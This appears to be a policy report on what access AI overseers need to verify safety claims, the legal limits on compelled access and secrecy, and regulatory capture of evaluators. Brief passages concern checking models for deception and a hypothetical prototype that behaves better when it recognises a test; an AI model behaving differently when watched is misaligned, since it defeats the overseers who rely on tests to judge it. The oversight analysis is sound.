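The access needed to verify a safety claim depends on the claim. If a developer says that its filter blocks 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, a verifier needs to know which requests the developer tried and how it counted successes, and then to try others. Access to the model's weights would add little. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report depended on evidence that was not in the published version. This supports a right to documents and answers as well as to the model, but nobody appears to have compared verifiers who had different amounts of each kind of access.

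There is even less evidence on reconstructing incidents. The Hugging Face investigators explained much of the attack without using the main model, but they needed the agents' message board to find out how much the transcripts left out. Investigators therefore need a second source to check the logs against and a way to search for material the developer did not select.

| Oversight task | Least access that the evidence supports | Basis |
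|---|---|---|
| Measuring discrimination | Black-box access with enough queries, or detailed individual records that include each person's group and the model's output | Experiment: Goyal and colleagues on small classifiers, Zaccour and colleagues on simulated audits |
| Testing dangerous capabilities | Queries to a version without safeguards, the right to fine-tune it, and at least 20 working days | Experiment for fine-tuning (Taylor and colleagues); judgement for the rest (Charnock and colleagues) |
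| Checking for deception | For familiar kinds of lie, the hidden layer nearest the output; for unknown behavior, full control over the input and the start of the reply, with training data and weights for harder cases. No level can rule deception out | Experiment, with mixed results: Goyal and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues and the 2025 auditing game |
| Verifying a safety claim | Internal test methods and full results, answers from staff, and enough use of the model to repeat the important tests | Judgement: Casper and colleagues, Seth and Sankarapu and METR's reviews |
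| Reconstructing an incident | Complete logs, including the model's raw reasoning, a second record to check them against, and interviews with staff | Judgement, mostly from the Hugging Face investigation |

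## Legal limits and the protection of secrets

A developer can challenge a demand for deep access in court by arguing that the overseer has asked for too much or cannot keep the information secret. American and European judges let governments demand a great deal from companies if the demand has a lawful purpose and is no wider than that purpose requires. They developed these rules in disputes over access to price lists and factory floors, so how they would apply them to a model's weights is partly guesswork.

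### American demands for records

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) set the usual test for an American agency's demand for information. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. About four years after the producers reported complying, the commission demanded detailed new reports showing that they still complied. Two companies refused, calling this a "fishing expedition" because the commission had no evidence against them.

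The court ruled for the commission, holding that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency does not need to suspect a violation, and "official curiosity" can be enough. Companies have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals and no right to withhold documents that incriminate them. Under this test, the FTC would not have to show that OpenAI had broken the law before enforcing its reported subpoena.

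However, one of the salt companies warned that if the commission could demand any "report" it liked, it might make car companies file automobiles. The court replied that the commission's power would stop well short of that. The same reasoning could help AI developers, because a law that lets an agency demand "information" about a model might not entitle the agency to the model itself. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by naming the weights, but the FRONTIER Act's access clause does not mention them.

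### Inspections and prior review

An inspector generally needs a warrant to enter a company's private premises without its consent. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) began when the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. Nobody had complained about the business. The court agreed with the owner but made warrants easy to get. The agency had to show only that it had chosen the business under reasonable standards, and a judge could issue the warrant without telling the owner, so inspections could still be a surprise. An AI inspectorate could probably meet this standard by publishing a schedule of routine visits and a method for choosing random ones.

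In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail. The court ruled five to four against the rule because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker hear their objections before they faced a penalty. It would have been enough for an officer to issue a simple subpoena on the spot and for an administrative law judge to hear any objection. The police could guard the register in the meantime if the officer reasonably suspected that the owner would alter it.

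An inspectorate should be able to immediately order a developer to preserve a model's weights, its logs and the means of running it, because the developer could delete them in minutes and a court might take weeks to consider the matter.

"Closely regulated" industries have less protection. The court in *Patel* counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Even there, the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the rules must limit inspectors' discretion. Frontier AI might qualify one day, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, that pervasive and regular regulation matters more than a long history of it. But AI regulation is not yet pervasive, and Little wrote in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the *Patel* ruling appeared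 to narrow the exception. An access law that depended on the exception would be risky.

Prior review also affects how a law should use daily fines. If a court took 60 days to reject a developer's objection, a fine of $1 million a day would reach $60 million, so a developer with a reasonable objection might not dare to raise it. The court in *Morton Salt* left open what it would do if an agency let ruinous penalties build up while avoiding a ruling. A statute could settle the question by suspending the fine during a prompt review, unless the objection was frivolous.

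### Trade secrets as property

American law treats a trade secret as property, and the government must pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to secrets held by a regulator. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data to get its pesticides registered. The company objected when the law let the agency disclose some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products.

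The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. The U.S. Supreme Court held that disclosure or use could be a taking only for data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. After that, Monsanto knew how the agency might use its data and submitted them anyway in exchange for a registration. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part, was "frankly puzzled" by the view that a heavily regulated company could not have expected secrecy before 1972.

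An AI law that states in advance who will see a secret, and why, would therefore be fairly safe from legal challenge if developers got permission to release their models in return. It would be less safe if applied to a prototype the developer never means to sell, because the developer is not asking the government for anything. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special government benefit like Monsanto's registration. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette companies' secret ingredient lists.

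Those disputes were about taking property or publishing secrets. If an official examines weights on the developer's own machines and takes no copy, the developer still has its secret, so its claim would be much weaker.

### Free speech and the SoCalGas case

Developers can also object under the First Amendment, which protects against compelled speech as well as censorship. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, because those parts forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A demand for existing test results is less open to that objection than a requirement to write an assessment of a model's dangers.

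The First Amendment also protects the right to associate with others. Southern California Gas (SoCalGas), a utility, used this right to defeat the advocate for its customers in the California Court of Appeal's *Southern California Gas Co. v. Public Utilities Com* (2023). The dispute began in 2019, when a group called Californians for Balanced Energy Solutions asked to join a case about reducing emissions from buildings. The Sierra Club, an environmental organization, alleged that SoCalGas had founded and funded the group to look like a grassroots movement. The company could lawfully spend its shareholders' money on political campaigns, but not money collected through customers' bills.

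California's Public Advocates Office began asking, outside any formal case, who had paid for SoCalGas's advocacy. SoCalGas produced a document meant to show that shareholders had paid, but it showed the work charged to a customer account. The company later called this an accounting error. Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported the regulator in court. Its *Southern California Gas Co. v. Public Utilities Comm’n of California* says the investigation found evidence that the company had charged advocacy spending to customer accounts.

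In August 2019 the office demanded all the contracts under that work order. SoCalGas handed over those that customers had partly funded and withheld those that it said only shareholders had funded. In May 2020 the office issued a subpoena giving the company three business days to provide access to its whole accounting system, which covered about 2,000 vendors and other parties. SoCalGas offered about 96 percent of the information under a confidentiality agreement. The office refused, and later asked for fines of $100,000 a day. The state's utilities commission ordered the company to comply but put off deciding on penalties.

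One of SoCalGas's main arguments in court was that the office had denied it a fair procedure by investigating outside a formal case. The judges disagreed, because the company had been able to object to an administrative law judge and then to the full commission. The ruling helps anyone designing an AI advocate, which would often work without an open case.

The court applied a two-step test to the First Amendment claim. SoCalGas first had to show, with objective facts, that disclosure would discourage others from associating with it. The court dismissed one executive's prediction that she would communicate more cautiously as a "subjective fear", but it accepted declarations from three outside public affairs organizations that they would be less willing to work with the company. The commission replied that the law already kept the records confidential. The court called that irrelevant because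 the organizations objected to the advocate itself seeing the records.

The commission then had to show that the demand served a compelling interest and was carefully tailored to it. It failed because the office's mandate is only to obtain the lowest possible rates for customers. The court reasoned that the office could check whether customers had paid for lobbying by looking only at customer accounts, so it did not need the shareholder accounts. The phrase "any information it deems necessary" covered only information necessary for the office's own duties. The court canceled the order for the shareholder data that the company claimed as protected, and upheld the rest of the order.

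The California Public Utilities Commission (2023) asked the state's supreme court to consider whether statements from a company's own contractors were enough to support such a claim. The court declined to hear the case in April 2023, almost four years after the inquiry began. *Southern California Gas Company v. Public Utilities Commission* (Artuso, 2024) quotes the company's lead lawyer as saying that the ruling vindicated the associational rights of "corporations, organizations, and all of us". SoCalGas (2023) then asked the commission to make the advocate return or destroy documents it had already received. The advocate filed its own petition to modify the order. Both petitions are listed as pending in Cal Advocates' *Legal Pleadings*, an undated list of filings that ends in January 2024.

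The ruling threatens demands for information about a developer's lobbying more than demands about its models, because testing whether a model can write malware does not involve political association. But a developer could easily collect statements from lobbying firms, or perhaps from outside evaluators, that disclosure would deter them from working with it.

The court's view of the mandate is more worrying for AI oversight, because the court assumed that errors in a set of accounts could be found from those accounts alone. The Hugging Face investigators, however, needed a second record to find the gaps in their transcripts. A law should therefore state that the overseer's duties include checking whether a developer's records are complete.

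### Limits in the European Union

European Union law relies more on proportionality, which means that an authority may demand only what it needs for its purpose. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it against cyberattack, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article specifically protects trade secrets and source code. The EU's founding treaties also bind officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs.

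The European Commission must explain a demand for information well enough for a company, and later a court, to judge whether it is necessary. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a demand sent to HeidelbergCement in a competition investigation because the Commission had asked a huge number of questions and given only vague reasons. A demand for "all information about systemic risk" from an AI developer could fail in the same way. Companies also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. The Commission can require facts and existing documents, but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law.

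Courts usually review demands later in the EU than in the United States. A company can ask the EU's courts to annul a demand, but it must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. In a 2015 case about Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could inspect premises without a judge's warrant, because courts could review the inspection afterwards. It still annulled two later inspections, because officials had been briefed before an earlier one on a suspicion outside its stated subject. These limits would apply if the Commission inspected OpenAI's premises under the Digital Services Act.

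Judges can also change how an authority reads sensitive material. In 2020 Facebook objected that the Commission's search terms would capture employees' private information. A judge suspended the demand for those documents until the Commission had set up a safer procedure. It created a virtual data room where a few officials examined the documents, with Facebook's lawyers present, before deciding which were relevant. The EU's General Court rejected Facebook's challenge in 2023, and the company appealed. The same arrangement could work for chatbot logs, although lawyers could not be present for the review of a million conversations.

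### Developers in other countries

A legal demand is much harder to enforce against a developer with no staff or property in the country. In October 2025 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a demand for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. American courts generally do not collect other countries' fines, so Ofcom would have to find assets in Britain or seek a court order restricting access to the site.

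The AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The representative usually will not have the weights. If the provider refuses to hand them over, the Commission can fine it or restrict its model in the EU, but cannot send officials to a data center outside the EU.

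The developer's own government may also forbid it to comply. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if it happens inside the United States. The US government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, so it could probably stop a British inspector from examining weights in California. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so a foreign overseer can run white-box tests without the developers' cooperation, but would still need it to get logs or training data.

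Regulators can ask their foreign counterparts for help. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the FTC to use its investigative powers on behalf of foreign agencies, but mainly in matters like fraud and deception. Countries that wanted the same kind of help with AI safety would need a new agreement. It should let one country test a model and share the results without moving the weights.

### Keeping secrets during an inspection

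The simplest safeguard is to do the work on the developer's premises and let nothing leave. Courts in American software disputes often require this for source code. The other side's experts read it in a locked room, on a computer without an internet connection, and can print only a limited number of pages. A frontier model is harder to isolate. It needs many specialized processors to run, so the room would have to connect to part of the developer's data center, and the overseer would rely on machines that the developer controls.

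Staged access reduces the amount of secret material an overseer sees. The overseer starts with documents and queries, and moves to activations or fine-tuning only if those don't answer an important question. This also makes a demand easier to defend as proportionate. Staging takes longer, so a preservation order should come first.

Security clearance helps keep out people with foreign ties or a financial interest, and criminal penalties discourage leaks. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority already face up to a year in prison. A new law should extend that penalty to outside experts working for the overseer. Neither measure protects much against a hacker who steals an honest inspector's password, which is another reason not to let inspectors keep copies.

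Privacy-enhancing technologies let someone analyze information without seeing all of it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two uses of software from OpenMined, a non-profit. In the simpler one, the video platform Dailymotion gave researchers invented data to write their code with, then ran the approved code on its real records. Without seeing those records, the researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

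The same approach could protect chatbot users, who have their own legal interests. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a person's long-term phone location records, even though a phone company holds them. Courts might also require a warrant for private conversations with a chatbot, even if the developer's own claim to privacy is weak.

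The second use was a trial by AISI and Anthropic. AISI wanted to question a model about biology without showing Anthropic the questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the weights from AISI. The trial went as follows:

1. Anthropic supplied a model. AISI supplied a set of biology questions and answers, and the code to put them to the model.
2. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. Both sides had to approve every computation.
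3. They loaded the model and the questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator is not supposed to be able to read.
4. The enclave ran the test in under two hours. It also produced certificates proving that it had run only the approved code.
5. AISI received the results it needed, and neither side saw the other's secret material.

The "secrets" in this trial were GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, and biology questions that anyone could download. Beers and Toner consider the basic research problems solved but acknowledge that the largest models will require significant engineering work. They conclude that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That conclusion is too strong for frontier models until someone repeats the trial with one.

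The method also has other weaknesses. The developer can veto any question, so Beers and Toner want legislation to override refusals. The certificates prove which code ran, but not that the model in the enclave is the one the developer uses. OpenMined proposed ways to detect a swapped model or deleted logs, but had not built them. The enclave may also be vulnerable. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from recent Intel and AMD enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so neither the developer nor the overseer should host it alone.

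An enclave cannot protect information contained in the results it releases. A test score reveals little about how a model works, but a researcher who exports millions of activations may learn a lot.

### A demand for an unreleased model

An American inspectorate might suspect that a developer's internal prototype behaves better when it recognizes a test. It might then demand access to record the prototype's activations during 500 tasks and fine-tune a temporary copy. No court appears to have ruled on a demand like this, but existing cases suggest how an inspectorate could design one.

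| Design feature | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| The statute names weights, activations and fine-tuning | The agency can demand only "reports" or "information" |
| The agency's duties cover risks from internal use and the completeness of records | The demand is outside its mandate, as in the SoCalGas case |
| The request identifies the model, tasks and dates, and explains why documents and queries are not enough | The demand is too vague, irrelevant or disproportionate |
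| A judge rules on objections within ten days, while fines are suspended and the developer preserves the model | The developer faces penalties before anyone neutral has reviewed the demand |
| The work takes place on isolated machines, nobody removes the weights, and the agency deletes the copy afterwards | The government is taking a trade secret or exposing it to theft |

A demand with these features would have a good chance of being upheld in court. The chance would be much lower if the same agency, acting on the same suspicion, demanded that the developer send all its weights and research messages to a government server.

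The statute could also let the inspectorate add related tests during an inspection and give the developer a day or two to object. Otherwise, each new question could require a new demand and another ten-day wait.

The least certain legal question is how much help the developer must give. The inspectorate might need the developer's engineers to restart the prototype or write new software for recording activations. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the order was unreasonably burdensome and compelled speech in the form of code, but the FBI got into the phone another way and no higher court decided the question. An access law should state what technical help a developer owes and who pays for it, and should let the inspectorate bring its own tools where possible.

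## Who controls the overseer

A developer that has to open its systems to an overseer can still try to influence what the overseer looks for and reports. So can a president who favors one company over another, or a donor who pays the overseer's salaries. An overseer therefore needs independence from developers, the government of the day and its funders, but protection against one often means depending more on another. The state funds Britain's AI Security Institute, so a minister could cut its budget but a developer could not. METR takes no payment from developers and relies largely on donations, so it has to keep its donors' support.

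### How companies win over their regulators

The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gave the classic account of why regulators end up serving the companies they regulate. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. A state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products and fix prices. Companies often prefer restrictions on competitors to subsidies, because newcomers would take a share of any subsidy. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

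Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with trains over short distances, so railroads with short average hauls had the most to lose. After allowing for farm trucks and road quality, he found that a state's limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in its average rail haul. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

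Industries usually win contests for influence over their regulators because each consumer has too little at stake to organize, as with electricity rates. ProMarket (2021) lists the industries' methods as lobbying, campaign money and jobs for politicians after they leave office. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so they should find it easy to organize.

But the theory has limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Another ProMarket essay, on the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists overclaiming first among its five core weaknesses. Most of Stigler's examples concern prices and competition, so they are better evidence that large developers might seek rules their smaller rivals can't afford than that a safety inspector would hide a dangerous test result.

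### Ties between evaluators and developers

Money is the most obvious way to influence an evaluator. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. At the same time, the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems. Epoch's contract had barred it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. The score may well have been fair, because Epoch had kept some problems back as a check, but readers could not take the funding into account until Epoch disclosed it.

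Commercial testers such as the security company Irregular count OpenAI and Anthropic among their customers. Even METR uses developers' models for free, and a developer could refuse to allow that next time.

An evaluator's funders can have interests of their own. Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three Hugging Face investigators, has received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the investigation. But a rule covering only an evaluator's own investments would not reveal this connection, so conflict-of-interest declarations should include major funders' holdings.

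Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who started the organization that METR grew out of and later became head of safety at the US government's AI testing institute. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Britain's institute, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know from experience how developers work, and an overseer would be much weaker without such staff. Future jobs are probably a greater danger than past ones, because an inspector who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it.

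Developers can also influence an overseer through information, without paying or hiring anyone. Burnat and Davidson cite research showing that the EU's AI Act relies on technical standards from bodies that AI vendors influence, so an honest official could enforce rules that the vendors helped to write. In their worked example, if capture halved the effect of an independent audit that was just strong enough to eliminate harm, the probability of harm would be a little over 18 percent when switching is expensive.

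A shared outlook is harder to detect. Evaluators and developers often read the same research, have the same friends and worry about the same risks. They may agree that a model is safe because they have all overlooked the same problem. Disclosure rules don't help with this, but it might help to hire some people from other fields, such as accident investigation or public health.

Still, an overseer need not always keep its distance from industry. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that it is an empirical question when a close relationship serves the public. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, got better data because OpenAI's staff were willing to work with them.

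### Giving a public group the regulator's powers

Cooperation and capture tend to grow under the same conditions, as Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Repeated dealings help a regulator and a company solve problems together, but also give each time to find out whether the other is open to a corrupt bargain. They cite a study of 96 Australian regulators, which were less likely to prosecute if they dealt with few companies, covered a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly or hired many inspectors from the industry. An AI inspectorate would probably meet all four conditions.

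Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) describes capture with a simple game. A company can comply or evade, and a regulator can be lenient or punish. A captured regulator gives the company's interests a weight of *α* and its own a weight of 1 − *α*. If the company evades, the regulator's gain from punishing it in a single round is

gain = *α*(*P* − *T*) + (1 − *α*)(*P* − *S*)

Here *T* is what the company gets from evading a lenient regulator, *S* is what the lenient regulator gets, and *P* is what each gets if the regulator punishes. With common textbook values of 5 for *T*, 1 for *P* and 0 for *S*, the regulator's gain from punishing is 1 − 5*α*, which reaches zero when *α* is one-fifth. Fairly mild sympathy for the company is therefore enough to remove the regulator's immediate reason to punish it. The same sympathy makes the regulator less inclined to harass a compliant company,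 which is why Ayres and Braithwaite consider some forms of capture desirable.

Their remedy, tripartism, brings a public-interest group into the relationship. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A company that had won over the regulator would have to win over the group as well. California's utility advocate has some of these rights, but Florida's could not stop a settlement it had refused to sign.

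The company could capture the group too. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the group's position should be contestable, so that rivals can watch for a sellout and compete to replace it. Even the threat of participation may help. In the early 1980s an Australian consumer federation could staff only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It declined seats on some of the others "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes, so those committees knew that it might join later.

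Someone also has to choose the group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting political parties put their choices to voters, or giving every citizen a voucher to assign to a group and having the state favor the groups that receive the most vouchers.

Contestability would be difficult to arrange for frontier AI because a group's rivals can judge its work only if they see much of the same evidence. Letting five groups instead of one read classified tests of a model's ability to help make weapons would raise the risk of a leak. Lawmakers could give one advocate full access and let other groups see redacted records and take part in hearings, but those groups would then find it harder to notice if the advocate had become too lenient.

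The proposal also lacks strong evidence. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical. A critique, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

### The Gujarat experiment

The evidence is better on how to keep private auditors honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of 473 factories were randomly assigned to new audit rules, and the rest stayed under the old ones.

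| Change in Gujarat | Purpose | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random | Factories could not shop for a lenient auditor | A public office assigns an evaluator to each developer |
| A central pool paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 | The fee covered the real cost and did not depend on the result | Developers pay a compulsory charge into a common fund |
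| Independent engineers rechecked 20 percent of readings without warning | False readings could be caught | A second team repeats some tests and rereads some transcripts |
| In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more | Accuracy paid better than leniency | Harder to copy, because experts often disagree about the right answer |

Under the old rules, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the independent engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

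The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new ones applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The estimated change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The worst polluters made most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group also influenced the average, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

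Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A generous fee, for example, would not stop a factory from choosing a lenient auditor. The accuracy bonus seems to have had its own effect, because when the bonus began, reported pollution jumped under the new rules but stayed roughly flat under the old ones. But they did not randomize the bonus separately, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

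J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat next introduced software, in 2015, that assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials have any choice. Factories also began paying a fixed price for audits. J-PAL is a research center that promotes experiments on social policy, and the four researchers belong to its network. It reports that pollution fell by 28 percent in the experiment, but that figure combines air and water pollutants, which obscures the weaker result for air.

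The experiment supports assigning auditors to AI developers and paying them from a common fund, neither of which the FRONTIER Act requires. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If there were only four qualified AI evaluators, a developer would have a one in four chance of drawing the same one the next year, and could get to know all four fairly quickly. Rechecking is also harder for AI. An engineer can take a second water sample with standard equipment, but two competent teams might reach different conclusions about a model because they tried different prompts. A second team could still check whether the first had run the tests it reported and whether it had left out any bad results.

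### Inspecting the auditors

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect private financial auditors. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and the firms must hand over their working papers. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the US system has something like Gujarat's rechecks but not its random assignment or common fund. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

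Inspections seem to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom were based in countries that blocked the PCAOB's inspectors. Auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests they trusted the figures more. Neither study measured fraud directly, and auditors might also issue extra warnings to protect themselves.

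In 2023, 46 percent of the audits the board reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, usually because the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The figure fell to 39 percent in 2024. These percentages overstate the problem across the market because the board concentrates on riskier audits. Even so, inspections alone don't seem to remove the pressure to please a paying client.

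Chinese authorities kept the board's inspectors out for years and let them in only after Congress passed a further law. The 2020 law threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect, and China admitted the inspectors two years later. They reviewed eight audits by two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven.

The board's staff have also leaked confidential information to an audit firm that had hired them or that they hoped would. In 2015 one of the board's inspectors left for KPMG and took a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. A second member of staff joined KPMG and brought more information, and a third, who was hoping for a job there, leaked later lists. KPMG used the lists to review some of its work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million over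 this and over cheating on internal training tests. A mandatory one-year wait before joining KPMG would have made the first inspector's list out of date, but it would not have stopped the leaks by someone still on the board's staff.

The PCAOB is fairly well protected from the audit industry's financial influence, because public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, but it is much less protected from political influence. The SEC appoints its members, can dismiss them and approves its budget. In 2021, the SEC removed the board's chairman a few months after a new president took office.

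### What remains of protection from removal

Congress used to protect regulators from the president by giving them fixed terms and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or similar reasons. The US Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, the court ruled six to three that this restriction was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed it.

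The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the court considers executive. The majority also argued that voters know whom to blame when one elected person controls the government, whereas agencies that are independent of the president may become more dependent on Congress. The dissent answered that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and that the ruling left their status unclear.

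The ruling would almost certainly cover an AI inspectorate that could write rules, impose fines and take developers to court, but it might not cover one that only investigated and published its findings. The majority noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" can aid Congress rather than form part of executive power, and left the exact boundary open. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the court says an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Forcing a developer to hand over its weights might count, so protection from removal is safest for a body that has no power to compel access.

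Congress could not solve this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court preserved the central bank's protection by five votes to four (DLA Piper, 2026). But it barred Congress from giving the bank regulatory powers remote from monetary policy (Jones Day, 2026).

The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a president's influence, such as requiring Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority for each decision. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from each party. But a president could fire the two and leave their seats empty, which would leave the commission unable to act. That might protect companies from an abusive regulator, but it would also help a developer avoid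 inspection.

State bodies and congressional offices avoid most of the problem. The ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials, so states can still protect their own overseers, unless Congress overrides the state law that created them. The president also cannot dismiss the head of Congress's Government Accountability Office, who serves a single 15-year term. Such an office could examine developers and report to Congress, but the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so someone else would have to order a dangerous model off the market.

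### Release controls in 2026

In June and July 2026 the White House controlled access to frontier models without a new agency or law. An executive order in June created a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not fully restored until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports these events and describes the result as licensing in practice.

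The controls then extended to individual customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had each run a program that gave organizations it chose early use of models with strong hacking abilities. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the lists of members, under a program called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. *The Information* reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

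There may have been good security reasons for these decisions, since a model that finds software weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders. But outsiders haven't seen the criteria, so they can't tell whether officials treated the two companies alike. A company that depends on such decisions has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the president. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a prompt appeal to a court. A judge could then overturn a decision that didn't meet the criteria, which would restrain even an official whom the president can fire at any time.

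### Boards outside government

After the president posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from *Slaughter* in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. He argues that any new federal AI regulator would end up answering to the White House, whether it was a cabinet department, an office that could block releases or an industry body reporting to the Treasury. He wants an independent board to write standards for frontier developers, and auditors to check that developers follow them.

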